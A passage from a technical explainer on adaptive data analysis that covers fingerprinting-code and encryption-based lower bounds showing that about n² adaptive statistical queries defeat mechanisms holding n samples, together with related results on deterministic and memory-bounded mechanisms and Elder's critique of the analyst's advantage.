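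A modest sample therefore holds enough information to answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but the known method for answering them takes exponential time. Efficient mechanisms can answer only about n² queries from a sample of n points. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues, 2023) gives both the upper and lower bounds on the sample size needed for k queries at α = 0.1. A sample of about √k points is enough for an efficient mechanism, up to logarithmic factors. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient mechanism can answer k queries with a sample that grows more slowly than √k. This limit does not apply to some special distributions, such as the dense ones that Huh studies.

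## How can an analyst recover the sample from accurate answers?

The majority-vote attack fails if the mechanism adds enough noise, or if it uses the fact that every attribute is a fair coin flip and replies 0. Steinke and Ullman built a longer attack that defeats every natural mechanism, with or without noise. The analyst uses about n² queries to find out which data points are in the mechanism's sample, then asks a query that is uninformative on exactly those points, so the mechanism has to guess.

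### Why knowing the distribution does not help

Let D be the uniform distribution on the whole numbers from 1 to N, where N = 2000n. Everyone knows D, so a natural mechanism knows that each number has weight 1/N. But it receives the values of a query q only on its n sample points, not on the other numbers.

Two queries can both equal 0 on the sample while one equals +1 and the other −1 everywhere else. Their true answers are about 0.9995 and −0.9995, but a natural mechanism must give both the same reply or, if it uses randomness, replies with the same distribution. Hardt and Ullman impose this condition in every internal state the mechanism can reach, so storing earlier queries does not help. Whatever the mechanism replies, its error on at least one of the two queries is nearly 1. More computing time makes no difference, because the mechanism's input does not include the queries' values outside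 the sample.

An analyst who does not know S cannot write down such a pair. If the analyst chooses a query without information about S, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its values on the sample almost always represent its values on the rest of the population. The attack therefore has to find S. The population is large so that S makes up at most 0.05% of it, and setting a query to 0 on all of S barely changes the true answer.

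### Fingerprinting codes

The method for finding S comes from copyright protection. Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced *fingerprinting codes* for a company that sells a film to N customers and hides a different string of +1 and −1 marks in each copy. Up to n customers may pool their copies and publish a pirate version, choosing the mark at each position from those in their copies. Where all their copies carry the same mark, the pirate version must carry it too. The company must identify at least one pirate from the pirate version, and it should not blame honest customers. Gábor Tardos constructed essentially optimal codes, with a length of order n²·log N.

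An *interactive* fingerprinting code can identify every pirate, whereas a plain code is not guaranteed to identify more than one, because the group could publish one member's copy unchanged. In Steinke and Ullman's example of a television series, the company marks each episode separately, finds the pirated version online, and cancels the subscription of any customer it identifies. The remaining pirates must then work from their own copies of the next episode.

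The same scheme works on a mechanism:

| Television series | Adaptive data analysis |
|---|---|
| All N customers | All N possible data points |
| The pirates | The points in the sample |
| The marks in one episode | The values of one query |
| The mark in the pirated episode | The mechanism's answer, rounded to +1 or −1 |
| Cancelling a subscription | Setting later queries to 0 on that point |

The accuracy requirement serves the same purpose as the rule about shared marks. If a query equals +1 on the whole population, its true answer is 1, so an accurate answer is positive. A natural mechanism is like the pirates because it has only the marks, here the query's values, on its own sample points.

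Stated as a game, the interactive version runs as follows.

1. The mechanism holds a set S of n of the N points. The analyst does not know S.
2. In each round the analyst assigns +1 or −1 to every point. The mechanism receives only the values on its remaining points and replies +1 or −1.
3. The analyst may accuse any points. Accused points that belong to S drop out of it.

A reply is *inconsistent* if the query does not take that value at any point in the population. The analyst must force an inconsistent reply without accusing too many points outside the sample S. As long as one point in S has not been accused, the mechanism can stay consistent by replying with the query's value at that point. An analyst that can force an inconsistent reply whatever strategy the mechanism uses must therefore be able to accuse all of S.

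Steinke and Ullman constructed a code that does this in O(N²) rounds. It makes at most N/1000 false accusations, except with negligible probability. Since N = 2000n, the number of rounds is of order n².

### How the scores work

The analyst keeps a score for each of the N points, starting at 0. In each round it does the following.

1. It chooses a bias p. With probability 1/4 it draws p from between τ and 1 − τ, where τ = 1/(8n), with density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Otherwise it sets p to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
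2. It gives each point i the value cᵢ = +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, independently. These values form the query, except that the query is 0 on points the analyst has already accused.
3. It rounds the mechanism's answer to a = +1 or a = −1.
4. It adds a·φₚ(cᵢ) to the score of each point i, where

φₚ(+1) = √((1 − p)/p) and φₚ(−1) = −√(p/(1 − p)).

When p is 0 or 1, it leaves the scores unchanged.

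5. It accuses every point whose score exceeds a threshold σ.

(The values 1/4 and 1/(8n) apply to a mechanism that must answer every query accurately.)

Suppose p = 0.2, so about one point in five has the value +1. If the mechanism's rounded answer is +1, each point with value +1 gains 2, and each point with value −1 loses 0.5. If the answer is −1, the signs reverse. Agreement on a rare value counts for more because it is less likely by chance. A point whose value is independent of the answer gains nothing on average, since 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The scaling also gives φₚ(cᵢ) a variance of 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

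### Why accurate answers give the sample away

The true answer to each query is close to 2p − 1, with a new p drawn by the analyst each time, whereas in the majority-vote attack it is always 0. The mechanism can estimate p only from the query's values on its sample, so its answers must depend on those values.

The size of this dependence follows from a short calculation. Consider one round before any accusations, and let g(p) be the mechanism's average rounded answer when the bias is p. A change in p affects this average only by making some patterns of sample values more likely and others less. For a given pattern, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to p is the sum of φₚ(cᵢ) over the sample, divided by √(p(1 − p)). It follows that

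E[a · Σ φₚ(cᵢ)] = g′(p)·√(p(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over the points in S. The left side is the expected total gain in the sample's scores. Steinke and Ullman derive the same identity with Fourier analysis.

Now average over p. The density C/√(p(1 − p)) cancels the square root, which leaves

C·(g(1 − τ) − g(τ)).

The constant C is at least 1/π. An accurate mechanism answers −1 when every value is −1 and +1 when every value is +1, so g rises by almost 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. The sample's scores therefore gain a total of about 2/π, or 0.64, on each query with an intermediate bias. The rigorous bound is lower, at 0.48, because p stops a little short of 0 and 1.

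This holds for any natural mechanism. Noise can make the switch from −1 to +1 more gradual, and a different answering rule can move it to another value of p, but the total gain depends only on the answers at the two ends of the range of p. If p were drawn uniformly, a mechanism could reduce the gain by switching near 0 or 1, where √(p(1 − p)) is small. *Fingerprinting lemmas* are general results of this kind. *On Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) describes them as formalising the intuition that an accurate algorithm's output must correlate with its training data.

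Three quarters of the queries equal +1 everywhere or −1 everywhere. They do not change the scores, but they prevent the mechanism from hiding its sample with misleading answers. A natural mechanism that receives only +1s cannot distinguish a query that is +1 everywhere from one that happens to be +1 on its sample. If it often answers negatively in this case, it will soon do so on a query whose true answer is 1.

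### Why the analyst rarely accuses other points

The mechanism never receives the query's values on points outside S, so its answers are independent of those values once p is fixed. The score of an outside point is a random walk whose steps have mean 0 and variance at most 1, so after m queries with an intermediate bias it is typically about √m from zero. The step size can reach √(8n) when p is close to 0 or 1, so the construction keeps p away from those ends.

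This argument fails without the restriction to natural mechanisms. A mechanism that could evaluate queries at points outside its sample could answer with the values at one of those points, and the analyst would accuse the wrong point. It could also compute the true answer directly.

The length n² comes from comparing how fast the sample points' scores grow with how fast the random fluctuation grows. The n sample points together gain about 0.64 per intermediate query, so after m such queries their average score is about 0.64·m/n. This exceeds the random fluctuation of √m once m is larger than about 2.5·n².

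Suppose n = 100, N = 200,000, and the mechanism reports the sample average. Because τ is not negligible at this size, the total gain is slightly higher, about 0.67 per intermediate query. If the analyst removes no points, the scores change as follows.

| Intermediate queries | Average score in the sample | Average score outside it | Standard deviation of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67 | 0 | 100 |
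| 100,000 | 667 | 0 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,667 | 0 | 1,000 |

The two groups overlap almost completely after 10,000 queries, but after a million, a threshold of 3,500 separates them well. All 100 sample points nearly always cross it, along with about 90 of the 199,900 others. This takes about four million queries, or 400·n², including the constant queries.

Removing accused points speeds up the attack. The gain is then divided among fewer sample points, so their scores rise faster, while a removed point's score stops rising systematically because later answers no longer depend on its value. In this example, the sample average becomes inaccurate early. Once the analyst has accused 11 of the 100 sample points, a query that is 0 on those points and +1 on all others has a sample average of 0.89 and a true answer above 0.99. A better natural mechanism could ignore points whose value is always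 0 and average the rest, so the analyst continues until no sample points remain.

The proof that this always works compares two bounds on the sample's total score. If the answers are consistent, the total grows in proportion to the number of queries. But each point's score stays near σ after the analyst accuses it, so the total cannot rise far above nσ. After enough queries the two bounds contradict each other, so the mechanism must have given an inconsistent answer.

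The constants in the proof are very conservative. With at most N/1000 false accusations allowed, σ is about 53,000·n, and the attack takes about 4,000,000·n² queries. Allowing some false accusations shortens the code by a factor of about log N compared with allowing none.

The attack also works when the answers are very inaccurate. It uses only their signs, so Steinke and Ullman's theorem allows an error of up to 0.99. The theorem still holds if the mechanism exceeds that error on any fixed fraction of queries below one half, although the attack then takes longer. For a mechanism that may fail on 40% of queries, the bound is about 600 times larger.

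### What the analyst recovers

With N = 2000n, the allowance of N/1000 false accusations equals 2n, twice the sample size. The analyst may therefore end up with a list of 3n numbers, only a third of which belong to S. The analyst has still learned a lot about S, because a random number from the population has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in it.

Steinke and Ullman describe this attack as reconstructing the sample. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) argues that fingerprinting attacks are a form of *membership inference*, which means finding out whether a given record is in a dataset. The distinction matters for privacy because a mechanism can sometimes prevent anyone from extracting records even though it cannot hide who is included. In this attack, the analyst already knows all N possible points and learns only which ones are in the sample, but that is enough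 to make the mechanism give a wrong answer.

### The last query

Once the analyst's list covers S, the analyst can flip a coin to choose between two queries. Both are 0 on every listed point, and on all other points one is +1 and the other is −1. The list contains less than 0.2% of the population, so the true answer is above 0.998 for the first query and below −0.998 for the second. The mechanism receives n zeros in either case. Even if it has access to the analyst's program and can detect that this is the final query, it cannot determine the result of the coin flip, so its answer is wrong with probability at least 1/2.

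Three quarters of Steinke and Ullman's queries are already constant on all points outside the list, so their attack needs no separate last query. Once the whole sample is on the list, the mechanism faces this coin flip repeatedly, and its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is below one in a thousand. Nissim and colleagues describe the attack with a separate last query. They note that a mechanism that reports sample averages until then will fail on that query, whatever natural strategy it uses to answer it. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018) proves a variant in which the population has 8n/ε points for a target error of ε. If the mechanism answers the first k queries accurately, the final query's average on the sample differs clearly from its average on the population.

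The resulting theorem, as Nissim and colleagues state it, is:

*There is an efficient analyst that defeats every natural mechanism with Θ(n²) queries when D is the uniform distribution on the numbers 1 to 2000n. For every large enough n, with probability above 3/4, at least one answer misses the true average by more than 1/10.*

Here Θ(n²) means a number that grows in proportion to n². The theorem covers mechanisms with unlimited computing time, and the queries take only the values −1, 0 and 1. No attack that works on all natural mechanisms could use far fewer queries, because adding Gaussian noise to the sample average is a natural mechanism that answers about n² queries, up to logarithmic factors, to within a fixed error.

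The theorem also applies to programs that keep only part of a long data stream. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) concludes from it that storing a small set of elements is not enough to answer many adaptive queries about the whole universe of elements.

### The earlier route with n³ queries

Hardt and Ullman had proved a weaker version a few months earlier, using plain fingerprinting codes. A plain code identifies one sample point at a time, so their analyst works in n − 500 stages. In each stage, the analyst uses a new code of about n² queries to identify one point, then sets later queries to 0 on that point. This takes about n³ queries in total, because the analyst discards what it learned about the other points after each stage. The interactive code keeps every point's score throughout, which reduces the number of queries by a factor of about n.

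Their attack stops with up to 500 sample points still unidentified. The tracing procedure needs answers that match the average over the remaining sample, but the game guarantees only that they match the population average. With at least 500 points left, the two averages agree closely enough on 99% of the queries. With fewer, a mechanism might answer accurately for the population without revealing the remaining points. Steinke and Ullman avoid this problem by defining consistency in terms of the whole population.

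The unidentified points make Hardt and Ullman's last query less damaging. The query is 0 on the identified points. Elsewhere, the analyst flips a coin to decide whether the query is 0 everywhere or 1 on a random set containing 1/500 of the population. This set misses all 500 unidentified points about 37% of the time. The mechanism then receives only zeros whichever way the coin landed, so it cannot distinguish a true answer of 0 from one of about 0.002. The theorem therefore rules out only mechanisms that are accurate to within 1/2000, a much stricter requirement than 1/10.

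### Mechanisms without randomness

The best known natural mechanisms answer n² queries by adding noise or drawing random subsamples. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that an analyst with unlimited computing time can defeat any deterministic mechanism, one that uses no random numbers of its own, with about n·log n queries.

The attack on natural mechanisms works by elimination. Let D be uniform on the numbers from 1 to N = 20n, and let queries take the values 0 and 1. The analyst knows the mechanism's program, so it can compute the mechanism's reply on any possible sample. The analyst starts with all Nⁿ candidate samples and discards those that do not fit the replies so far. To do this quickly, it needs queries for which different candidates would produce different replies.

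To narrow down the candidate samples, the analyst uses *threshold queries*, which equal 1 on the numbers up to j and 0 above. The true answer is 0 at j = 0 and 1 at j = N, so an accurate mechanism's answer must rise from near 0 to near 1. Increasing j by one changes the query at a single number, and a natural mechanism can change its answer only if its sample contains that number. At first, only a small share of the candidates contain it, so the share that would lead to an answer above 0.5 rises gradually. The analyst asks the query at a j where this share is close to one half. Whatever the mechanism answers, a large share of the candidates would have led to a different answer, and the analyst can discard them.

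In later rounds, some numbers may appear in most of the remaining candidates, and changing the query's values on those numbers could change many replies at once. The analyst therefore sets every threshold query to 1 on all numbers that occur in at least 80% of the candidates. At most 5n/4 numbers occur that often, so this raises the true answers by at most 1/16. Cohen and colleagues prove that the analyst can then always find a query that either makes the mechanism err by more than 0.1 or eliminates at least a tenth of the candidates.

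For n = 10,000, if each query eliminates a tenth of the remaining candidates, the Nⁿ candidates are reduced to one within about 1.2 million queries, compared with n² = 100 million. When one candidate remains, the adjusted threshold queries all equal 1 on the entire sample. The mechanism must therefore treat them alike, although their true answers range from 1 down to 1/16 or less.

The much simpler majority-vote attack defeats exact sample averages after a number of queries proportional to n. The new theorem shows that no other deterministic rule can improve on this number by more than a logarithmic factor.

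### Beyond natural mechanisms

A deterministic mechanism that can read the whole query is harder to attack. Encrypting the queries makes efficient randomised mechanisms behave like natural ones, but it does not help against a deterministic mechanism, which could use the encrypted text as a source of random numbers. Cohen and colleagues instead hide the important values among random ones. Each number i has M possible locations, and only one, chosen at random, belongs to the population. The analyst chooses the query's values at the N real locations and fills all other entries with random bits.

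A mechanism whose sample does not include number i cannot determine which of i's M entries is real. If M is large enough, changing the real entry has almost no effect on the distribution of the mechanism's replies. The analyst can then draw neighbouring threshold queries jointly, adjusting the random entries so that replies to both fall on the same side of 0.5 for every sample without i, which is enough for the elimination attack. Because earlier queries may reveal something about the real locations, the proof makes M even larger.

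The result covers every deterministic mechanism, even one with unlimited computing time. With probability at least 9/10, the analyst forces an error greater than 0.1 within O(n·log n) queries. The attack requires a population hidden among 2^O(n²·log n) possible points, so a single data point takes on the order of n²·log n bits to write down. An earlier version, from July 2026, needed either a far larger set of points or public randomness available to both sides. Cohen and colleagues obtained the new proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6), then edited and verified it.

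Random bits help the mechanism only in proportion to their number. If the mechanism has b random bits, the analyst treats them as an unknown part of the sample, starts with 2ᵇ times as many candidates, and needs O(n·log n + b) queries to recover the sample. A mechanism therefore needs about n² random bits, up to logarithmic factors, to answer about n² queries, and known mechanisms use roughly that many.

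These attacks need a different analyst for each mechanism, whereas Steinke and Ullman's analyst defeats all natural mechanisms with one strategy. This difference is unavoidable because a randomised mechanism is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones. If one analyst could defeat every deterministic mechanism with n·log n queries, it would also defeat the Gaussian mechanism, which can answer about n² queries.

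A deterministic mechanism can do as well as a randomised one against an efficient analyst if pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. The mechanism gets the short string from its own data. With n = 10,000, it sets aside half of the sample and takes 70 blocks of 70 points from that half. In each block it compares the first 35 points with the last 35 in dictionary order and records which half comes first. Both orders are equally likely, so this gives 70 random bits. (If at least 95% of the points set aside are identical, the mechanism instead answers every query with its value at that point.) It then stretches the bits and uses them to generate the noise for answers from the other half of the sample. An efficient analyst that could make these answers fail could be used to tell the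 stretched string from true randomness. An analyst with unlimited time can instead try all 2⁷⁰ possible strings as part of its search.

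## How does encryption extend the attack to every efficient mechanism?

Ordinary software can evaluate a query at points outside its sample, unlike a natural mechanism. The analyst has to send each query in a usable form, such as a program that computes q(x) for any x. When D is uniform on the numbers from 1 to N = 2000n, the mechanism can run that program on all N numbers and average the results. For n = 10,000, this takes 20 million evaluations per query, and every answer is exact.

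Keeping D secret would not block this escape. Hardt and Ullman point out that the queries give the mechanism new information about D. For example, a query that lists values for N particular points reveals which points those are. The analyst therefore needs queries that the mechanism can evaluate only on its own sample points, and encryption makes this possible.

### One key for each data point

A private-key encryption scheme has three procedures: one generates random secret keys, one uses a key to turn a message into a ciphertext, and one uses the same key to recover the message. Steinke and Ullman's version of the attack uses such a scheme.

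1. The analyst generates N = 2000n independent secret keys s₁, …, s_N.
2. D is the uniform distribution on the N pairs (j, sⱼ). A data point is thus a number together with its key, and a sample of n points gives the mechanism at most n keys.
3. To ask a query with values c₁, …, c_N, the analyst encrypts each cⱼ under the key sⱼ and sends the list of N ciphertexts. The query's value at a point (j, s) is the result of decrypting the j-th ciphertext with s.
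4. If the analyst has already accused point j of being in the sample, the query is openly 0 there.

This is a legitimate statistical query. Anyone who holds a data point can compute the query's value on it, and the true answer is the average of the values cⱼ, with accused points counted as zero. The analyst chooses the values with the same fingerprinting code as before, and rounds and scores the replies the same way.

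The encryption has to be randomised, so that encrypting the same value twice gives different ciphertexts. Otherwise each key would produce only one ciphertext for +1 and one for −1, and the mechanism could detect when a hidden value repeats. Three quarters of the queries have the same value at every point, so the mechanism could soon infer which ciphertext stands for which value.

### Six points and a sample of two

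Suppose D is uniform on six points and the mechanism holds points 2 and 5. Each key contains one random sign for every query the analyst will ask. The analyst encrypts a value by multiplying it by the key's sign for that query, and multiplying by the same sign again recovers the value.

| Point | Value | Sign in the key | Ciphertext | Mechanism reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | – |
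| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | −1 | – |

The true answer is 1/3. The mechanism recovers −1 and +1, whose average is 0. It also has the other four ciphertexts, but each of the 16 possible patterns of hidden values would produce them with the same probability, so the true answer could be anything from −2/3 to 2/3. Averaging the ciphertexts gives −1/3, which has the wrong sign.

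Suppose the analyst has learned from earlier replies that the sample consists of points 2 and 5. It flips a coin to choose +1 or −1, then asks a query that is 0 on those two points and has the chosen value on all the others. The true answer is 2/3 or −2/3. The mechanism receives two zeros and four random signs in either case, so with probability at least 1/2 its reply is off by 2/3 or more. In the full attack the error is close to 1.

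### Why the other ciphertexts do not help

The keys in this example are as long as the list of queries. The full attack uses short keys, so the ciphertexts do contain information about the hidden values, but no efficient algorithm can extract it without the keys. An encryption scheme is secure if every efficient algorithm without the keys has at most a negligible advantage in distinguishing encryptions of messages it has chosen from encryptions of 0. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the key length.

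To apply this definition, the proof compares the real attack with an altered one that encrypts 0 for every point outside the sample. No real analyst could carry out the altered attack, because the analyst would need to know the sample from the start. In the altered attack, the mechanism receives nothing that depends on the values outside its sample, so it is in the same position as a natural mechanism. The fingerprinting code then guarantees that, except with negligible probability, the analyst makes at most N/1000 false accusations and the mechanism gives an inconsistent reply, meaning one that does not match the analyst's value at any point.

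Suppose that some efficient mechanism behaved noticeably differently in the two attacks. The following program would then break the encryption.

1. It picks the sample points at random and generates keys for them.
2. It plays out the whole game, running both the analyst and the mechanism. It encrypts the values at the sample points itself. For all other points it requests ciphertexts from an outside service whose keys it never receives. The service either encrypts the requested values or always encrypts 0.
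3. At the end it checks whether a particular event has happened, such as more than N/1000 false accusations, and outputs 1 if so.

The game is the real attack if the service encrypts the requested values, and the altered one if it encrypts zeros. Any noticeable difference in the event's probability between the two games would therefore reveal which kind of service the program is using, and secure encryption rules this out. The program can run the game without the missing keys because the queries contain only ciphertexts. The proof needs the mechanism to be efficient here because the program runs in polynomial time only if the mechanism does.

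In the altered attack, almost every point decrypts to 0, so the true answer to each query is within 0.0005 of 0, whatever values the analyst originally chose. Replies that are accurate in one attack can therefore be inaccurate in the other, so Steinke and Ullman compare the replies with the analyst's original values rather than with the true answers.

False accusations are rare in the altered attack, and hence in the real one too, so the accused points make up less than 1/500 of the population. If the original values are all +1, the true answer is still above 0.998, and any reply within 0.99 of it is positive. A mechanism that answers accurately in the real attack is therefore consistent with the original values. By the comparison between the two attacks, an efficient mechanism must be about as likely to be consistent in the altered attack, but the fingerprinting code makes that almost impossible.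 No efficient mechanism can therefore be accurate.

With encryption, changing a hidden value leaves the distribution of replies, taken over random keys and encryptions, the same as far as any efficient test can tell. This is enough for the fingerprinting argument, although the mechanism does not literally become natural. As Cohen and colleagues explain, changing a hidden value changes its ciphertext, which may change an individual reply.

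### The limit for efficient mechanisms

Secure private-key encryption exists if one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if it can be computed efficiently, but no efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x can find an input with that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because recovering the primes from their product appears to be hard. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Hardt and Ullman describe their existence as the minimal assumption of cryptography.

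Under this assumption, Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient mechanism with n samples can answer about n³ adaptive queries to within 1/2000. Steinke and Ullman's theorem is stronger in both respects:

*If one-way functions exist, there is a number of queries of order n² that no efficient mechanism with n samples can answer to within 0.99, even with probability 1/2.*

As with natural mechanisms, a single efficient analyst defeats all of them.

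Differentially private mechanisms already come close to this limit, so Steinke and Ullman conclude that in the worst case an efficient mechanism may as well be differentially private. They also prove that accurate answers to too many queries reveal the sample. In their setup, the analyst picks 2n possible points and the mechanism receives a random half of them. If an efficient mechanism answers order n² adaptive queries to within 1/1000 of the sample averages, the analyst can recover the sample with at most n/100 errors. The number n² is therefore also a threshold for privacy. An efficient mechanism can give the strong guarantee of differential privacy until the number of queries passes n², after which no accurate one can meet even a minimal standard of privacy.

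### How many possible data points the attack needs

The attack requires the number of possible data points to grow faster than any polynomial in n. If a data point is d bits long, there are 2^d possible points. About log₂(2000n) of the bits record the point's number, and the rest are its key. For n = 10,000, the point's number takes 25 bits, so with a 128-bit key, a record with 153 yes-or-no attributes is long enough.

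With 20-bit keys, the mechanism could try all of the million or so keys for each of the 20 million points, which takes about 2 × 10¹³ decryptions per query. It could identify the right keys using queries that have the same value at every point. The mechanism can read that value on its own sample, and the right key for any point always decrypts to it, whereas a wrong key does so only by chance. If 2^d is at most a polynomial in n, this search takes polynomial time and the attack fails.

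How slowly d may grow depends on the cryptographic assumption. Ordinary one-way functions are enough if d is at least some fixed power of n, however small. To cover every d that grows faster than log n, the proof needs one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, a stronger but still standard assumption.

Hardt and Ullman give genome studies as an example of data with many more attributes than records. Such a study may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome, which allows more than enough possible data points for the attack. The theorem rules out an efficient mechanism guaranteed to work for every distribution on records of that length. It does not imply that a mechanism would fail on real genetic data, since a genome is not a list of random keys.

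### Mechanisms with unlimited computing time

A mechanism with unlimited time could find 128-bit keys by the same search, since a few hundred constant queries would be enough to identify them. The analyst can defeat such a mechanism with the method from the six-point example, called a *one-time pad*, in which every key contains a fresh random sign for each query. Reusing a sign would reveal whether a hidden value had changed from one query to the next.

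With one-time pads, the ciphertexts the mechanism has no keys for have exactly the same distribution whatever values they encrypt. The mechanism therefore cannot distinguish the real attack from the altered one, and the proof does not need to limit the mechanism's computing time or assume that one-way functions exist. Steinke and Ullman conclude that no mechanism, efficient or not, can accurately answer O(n²) adaptive queries from n samples if data points may be O(n²) bits long. Hardt and Ullman's earlier version needed about n³ queries and data points about n³ bits long.

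Against the sample average with n = 100, the fingerprinting attack took about four million queries, so each of the 200,000 possible data points would need a key of four million signs, or half a megabyte. With 128-bit keys, each point would take 146 bits. A genome study with 500 patients has more than n² = 250,000 positions, but with the constant in Steinke and Ullman's proof, the attack would need about 10¹² positions.

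Private multiplicative weights can answer exponentially many queries given enough time, but this does not contradict the result. The mechanism needs a sample larger than √(log|X|), where |X| is the number of possible data points. When a data point is several times n² bits long, √(log|X|) is larger than the sample size n.

### Smaller errors

These theorems treat the allowed error α as a constant. A small change to the attack shows what happens as α shrinks. The analyst mixes D with a dummy point on which every query is 0, so that a draw comes from the old D with probability α/0.99 and is otherwise the dummy. All true answers shrink by that factor, and an error of α on the mixture corresponds to an error of 0.99 on the old D. Only about αn of the sample points now contain keys, so the mechanism needs αn to be at least of order √k. It follows that

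n ≥ √k/α, up to a constant.

A 2018 proof showed that the larger sample size of √k/α², which the older mechanisms need, is necessary if the answers must match both the population and the mechanism's own sample. The game requires them to match only the population, and Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, tried to extend the proof to that case. Their attack still gives a bound of about √k/α, but it needs only about α²k rounds of adaptivity, with about 1/α² queries in each. They noted that the larger bound would follow if a constant number of queries per round were enough.

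A mechanism by Gribelyuk, Lyu and colleagues has since settled the question the other way by nearly matching the smaller bound. The 2018 result implies that a mechanism that uses so few samples cannot always match its own sample when k is large and α is small.

Lyu and Talwar also studied very large numbers of queries about a finite set of possible data points. They proved that a mechanism needs at least about

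√(log|X|)·log k/α²

samples, up to a factor of log(1/α), even if it has unlimited computing time. If its answers must also match the sample, α² becomes α³, as in private multiplicative weights. The bound with α² closes the gap between the mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues for finite sets and the older lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

The attack hides the data with random masks, like one-time pads. Each data point contains a masked string of signs, and each round's queries reveal one more sign. The analyst keeps a score for every possible point. When a point's score becomes too high, all later queries are constant on that point, so its remaining signs stay hidden. This prevents the mechanism from getting all its answers from a few sample points and leaving the rest unexposed.

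### A limit on memory

Dinur and colleagues showed that the computational limit remains even if the mechanism has access to far more than n samples. In their version of the game, the mechanism first receives a complete description of D, including every key. It must reduce this description to a summary of s bits before the first query, then answer all k queries from the summary alone. The summary can be a random sample or anything else that fits in s bits.

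Ordinary encryption might not be secure in this game. The mechanism could store half of every key, or some function of all the keys together, and standard security definitions do not cover such leaks. Dinur and colleagues therefore add a step after the mechanism has written its summary. For each key, the analyst publishes a random hash function that compresses the key to a tenth of its length, and then encrypts with the compressed key. The mechanism cannot tailor its summary to the hash functions because the analyst chooses them afterward.

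If the mechanism keeps a summary of s bits and each key has λ bits, the ciphertexts provably stay unreadable for all but 2s/λ + 4 of the keys. A summary as long as n keys therefore lets the mechanism read ciphertexts under at most about 2n keys, however it compresses the keys. The earlier attack then works with the readable keys in place of the sample. If s is below a small constant times λ√k, the analyst forces an error above 1/10 with probability greater than 2/3. The proof assumes encryption that is secure against non-uniform adversaries, which are efficient algorithms that may also use fixed advice for each key length.

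An efficient mechanism therefore needs enough memory for about √k data points, whether it stores a random sample or a summary of the whole distribution. In this attack D has only about √k points, so a mechanism with a constant factor more memory could store all of D and answer any number of queries exactly.

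## Does the attack work only because the analyst knows more than the mechanism?

In all the encrypted attacks described so far, the analyst generates the secret keys, and the mechanism gets at most a small part of them. In 2016 Elder argued that this asymmetry makes the n² limit a poor guide to real research. The analysts in the proofs know D exactly, so they can compute q(D) themselves and have no reason to query a mechanism that holds only a finite sample. The proofs may therefore have little bearing on people who query data to learn from it. Nissim and colleagues later conceded that an analyst with complete knowledge of D would have little need for such queries.

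### What the analyst knows in each attack

The encryption-based attacks of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman fit Elder's description, because the analyst holds every key. The analyst also relies on prior knowledge in the Gaussian example. It knows that the true averages are 0, so it can treat the sign of each sample average as the sign of that average's error.

In the majority-vote attack on a contest leaderboard, by contrast, the attacker knows nothing about the hidden labels. Elder attributes the attack's success to public information that the sample average does not use: the population is much larger than the sample, and the sampled labels give no information about the others.

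Defenders of the original game can reply that the analyst is only a device for worst-case analysis. That is a good reason to use a powerful analyst when proving that a mechanism works because, as Huh points out, a mechanism that withstands an analyst who chose D also withstands one who doesn't know D.

Impossibility results do not carry over in the same way. A proof that an analyst with all the keys can defeat every efficient mechanism does not show that an analyst without them can. An analyst without the keys could send the same ciphertexts only by guessing them, and the chance of guessing even one 128-bit key is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The 2014 theorems rule out an efficient mechanism that works for every distribution and every analyst, but they leave open whether one could work for every analyst who starts with no advantage over the mechanism. Elder's objection raises that question but does not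 show that more than n² queries are possible.

### A game with a public prior

To study this question, Elder changed the start of the game. D is now drawn at random from a public prior, which gives each candidate distribution a probability, and neither side learns which one was drawn. The mechanism then receives its n points and answers queries, which in this version take values between 0 and 1. Elder puts no limit on either side's computing time.

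The baseline mechanism reports the *posterior mean*. It starts with the prior weight of each candidate distribution Dⱼ, multiplies it by the probability of drawing the sample from Dⱼ, and rescales the results to weights wⱼ′ that sum to 1. Its reply to a query q is

w₁′·q(D₁) + w₂′·q(D₂) + …

This average remains the right one however the analyst chooses q. The analyst learns about D only from replies that the mechanism computed from the sample, so the choice of query tells nothing more about D to anyone who already has the sample. Adaptivity can cause a large error only if the analyst finds a query whose value still varies widely across the surviving candidates.

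In the Gaussian example, suppose that the true average of each attribute is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The posterior mean is then the sample average multiplied by n/(n + 1/v). With 10,000 records, 400 attributes and v = 1/10,000, this factor is one half. If the analyst combines the signs into one diagonal direction, as before, the sample average is about 0.23. The posterior mean is 0.11, and the true value is typically within 0.01 of that.

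The majority vote fails for a similar reason. If the population is a million items with coin-flip labels and the mechanism holds 10,000 of them, then after 400 random opening queries the final list of guesses matches about 56.4% of the labels in the sample. The posterior mean, calculated with the other 990,000 items as half right, is 50.06%, which is correct to within about 0.05 percentage points. The opening replies still reveal the same signs, but the query built from them no longer gets an inaccurate answer.

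### A problem that defeats the posterior mean

Elder then looked for difficulties that remain when the analyst and the mechanism start with the same knowledge. In the *linear classification* problem, each data point is a random string of m bits with a label. A hidden rule selects some of the bits and labels a string 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule may also flip every label. All 2^(m+1) rules are equally likely, and each informative data point rules out half of those that remain. With n = m points, the probability that exactly two rules remain is more than one half.

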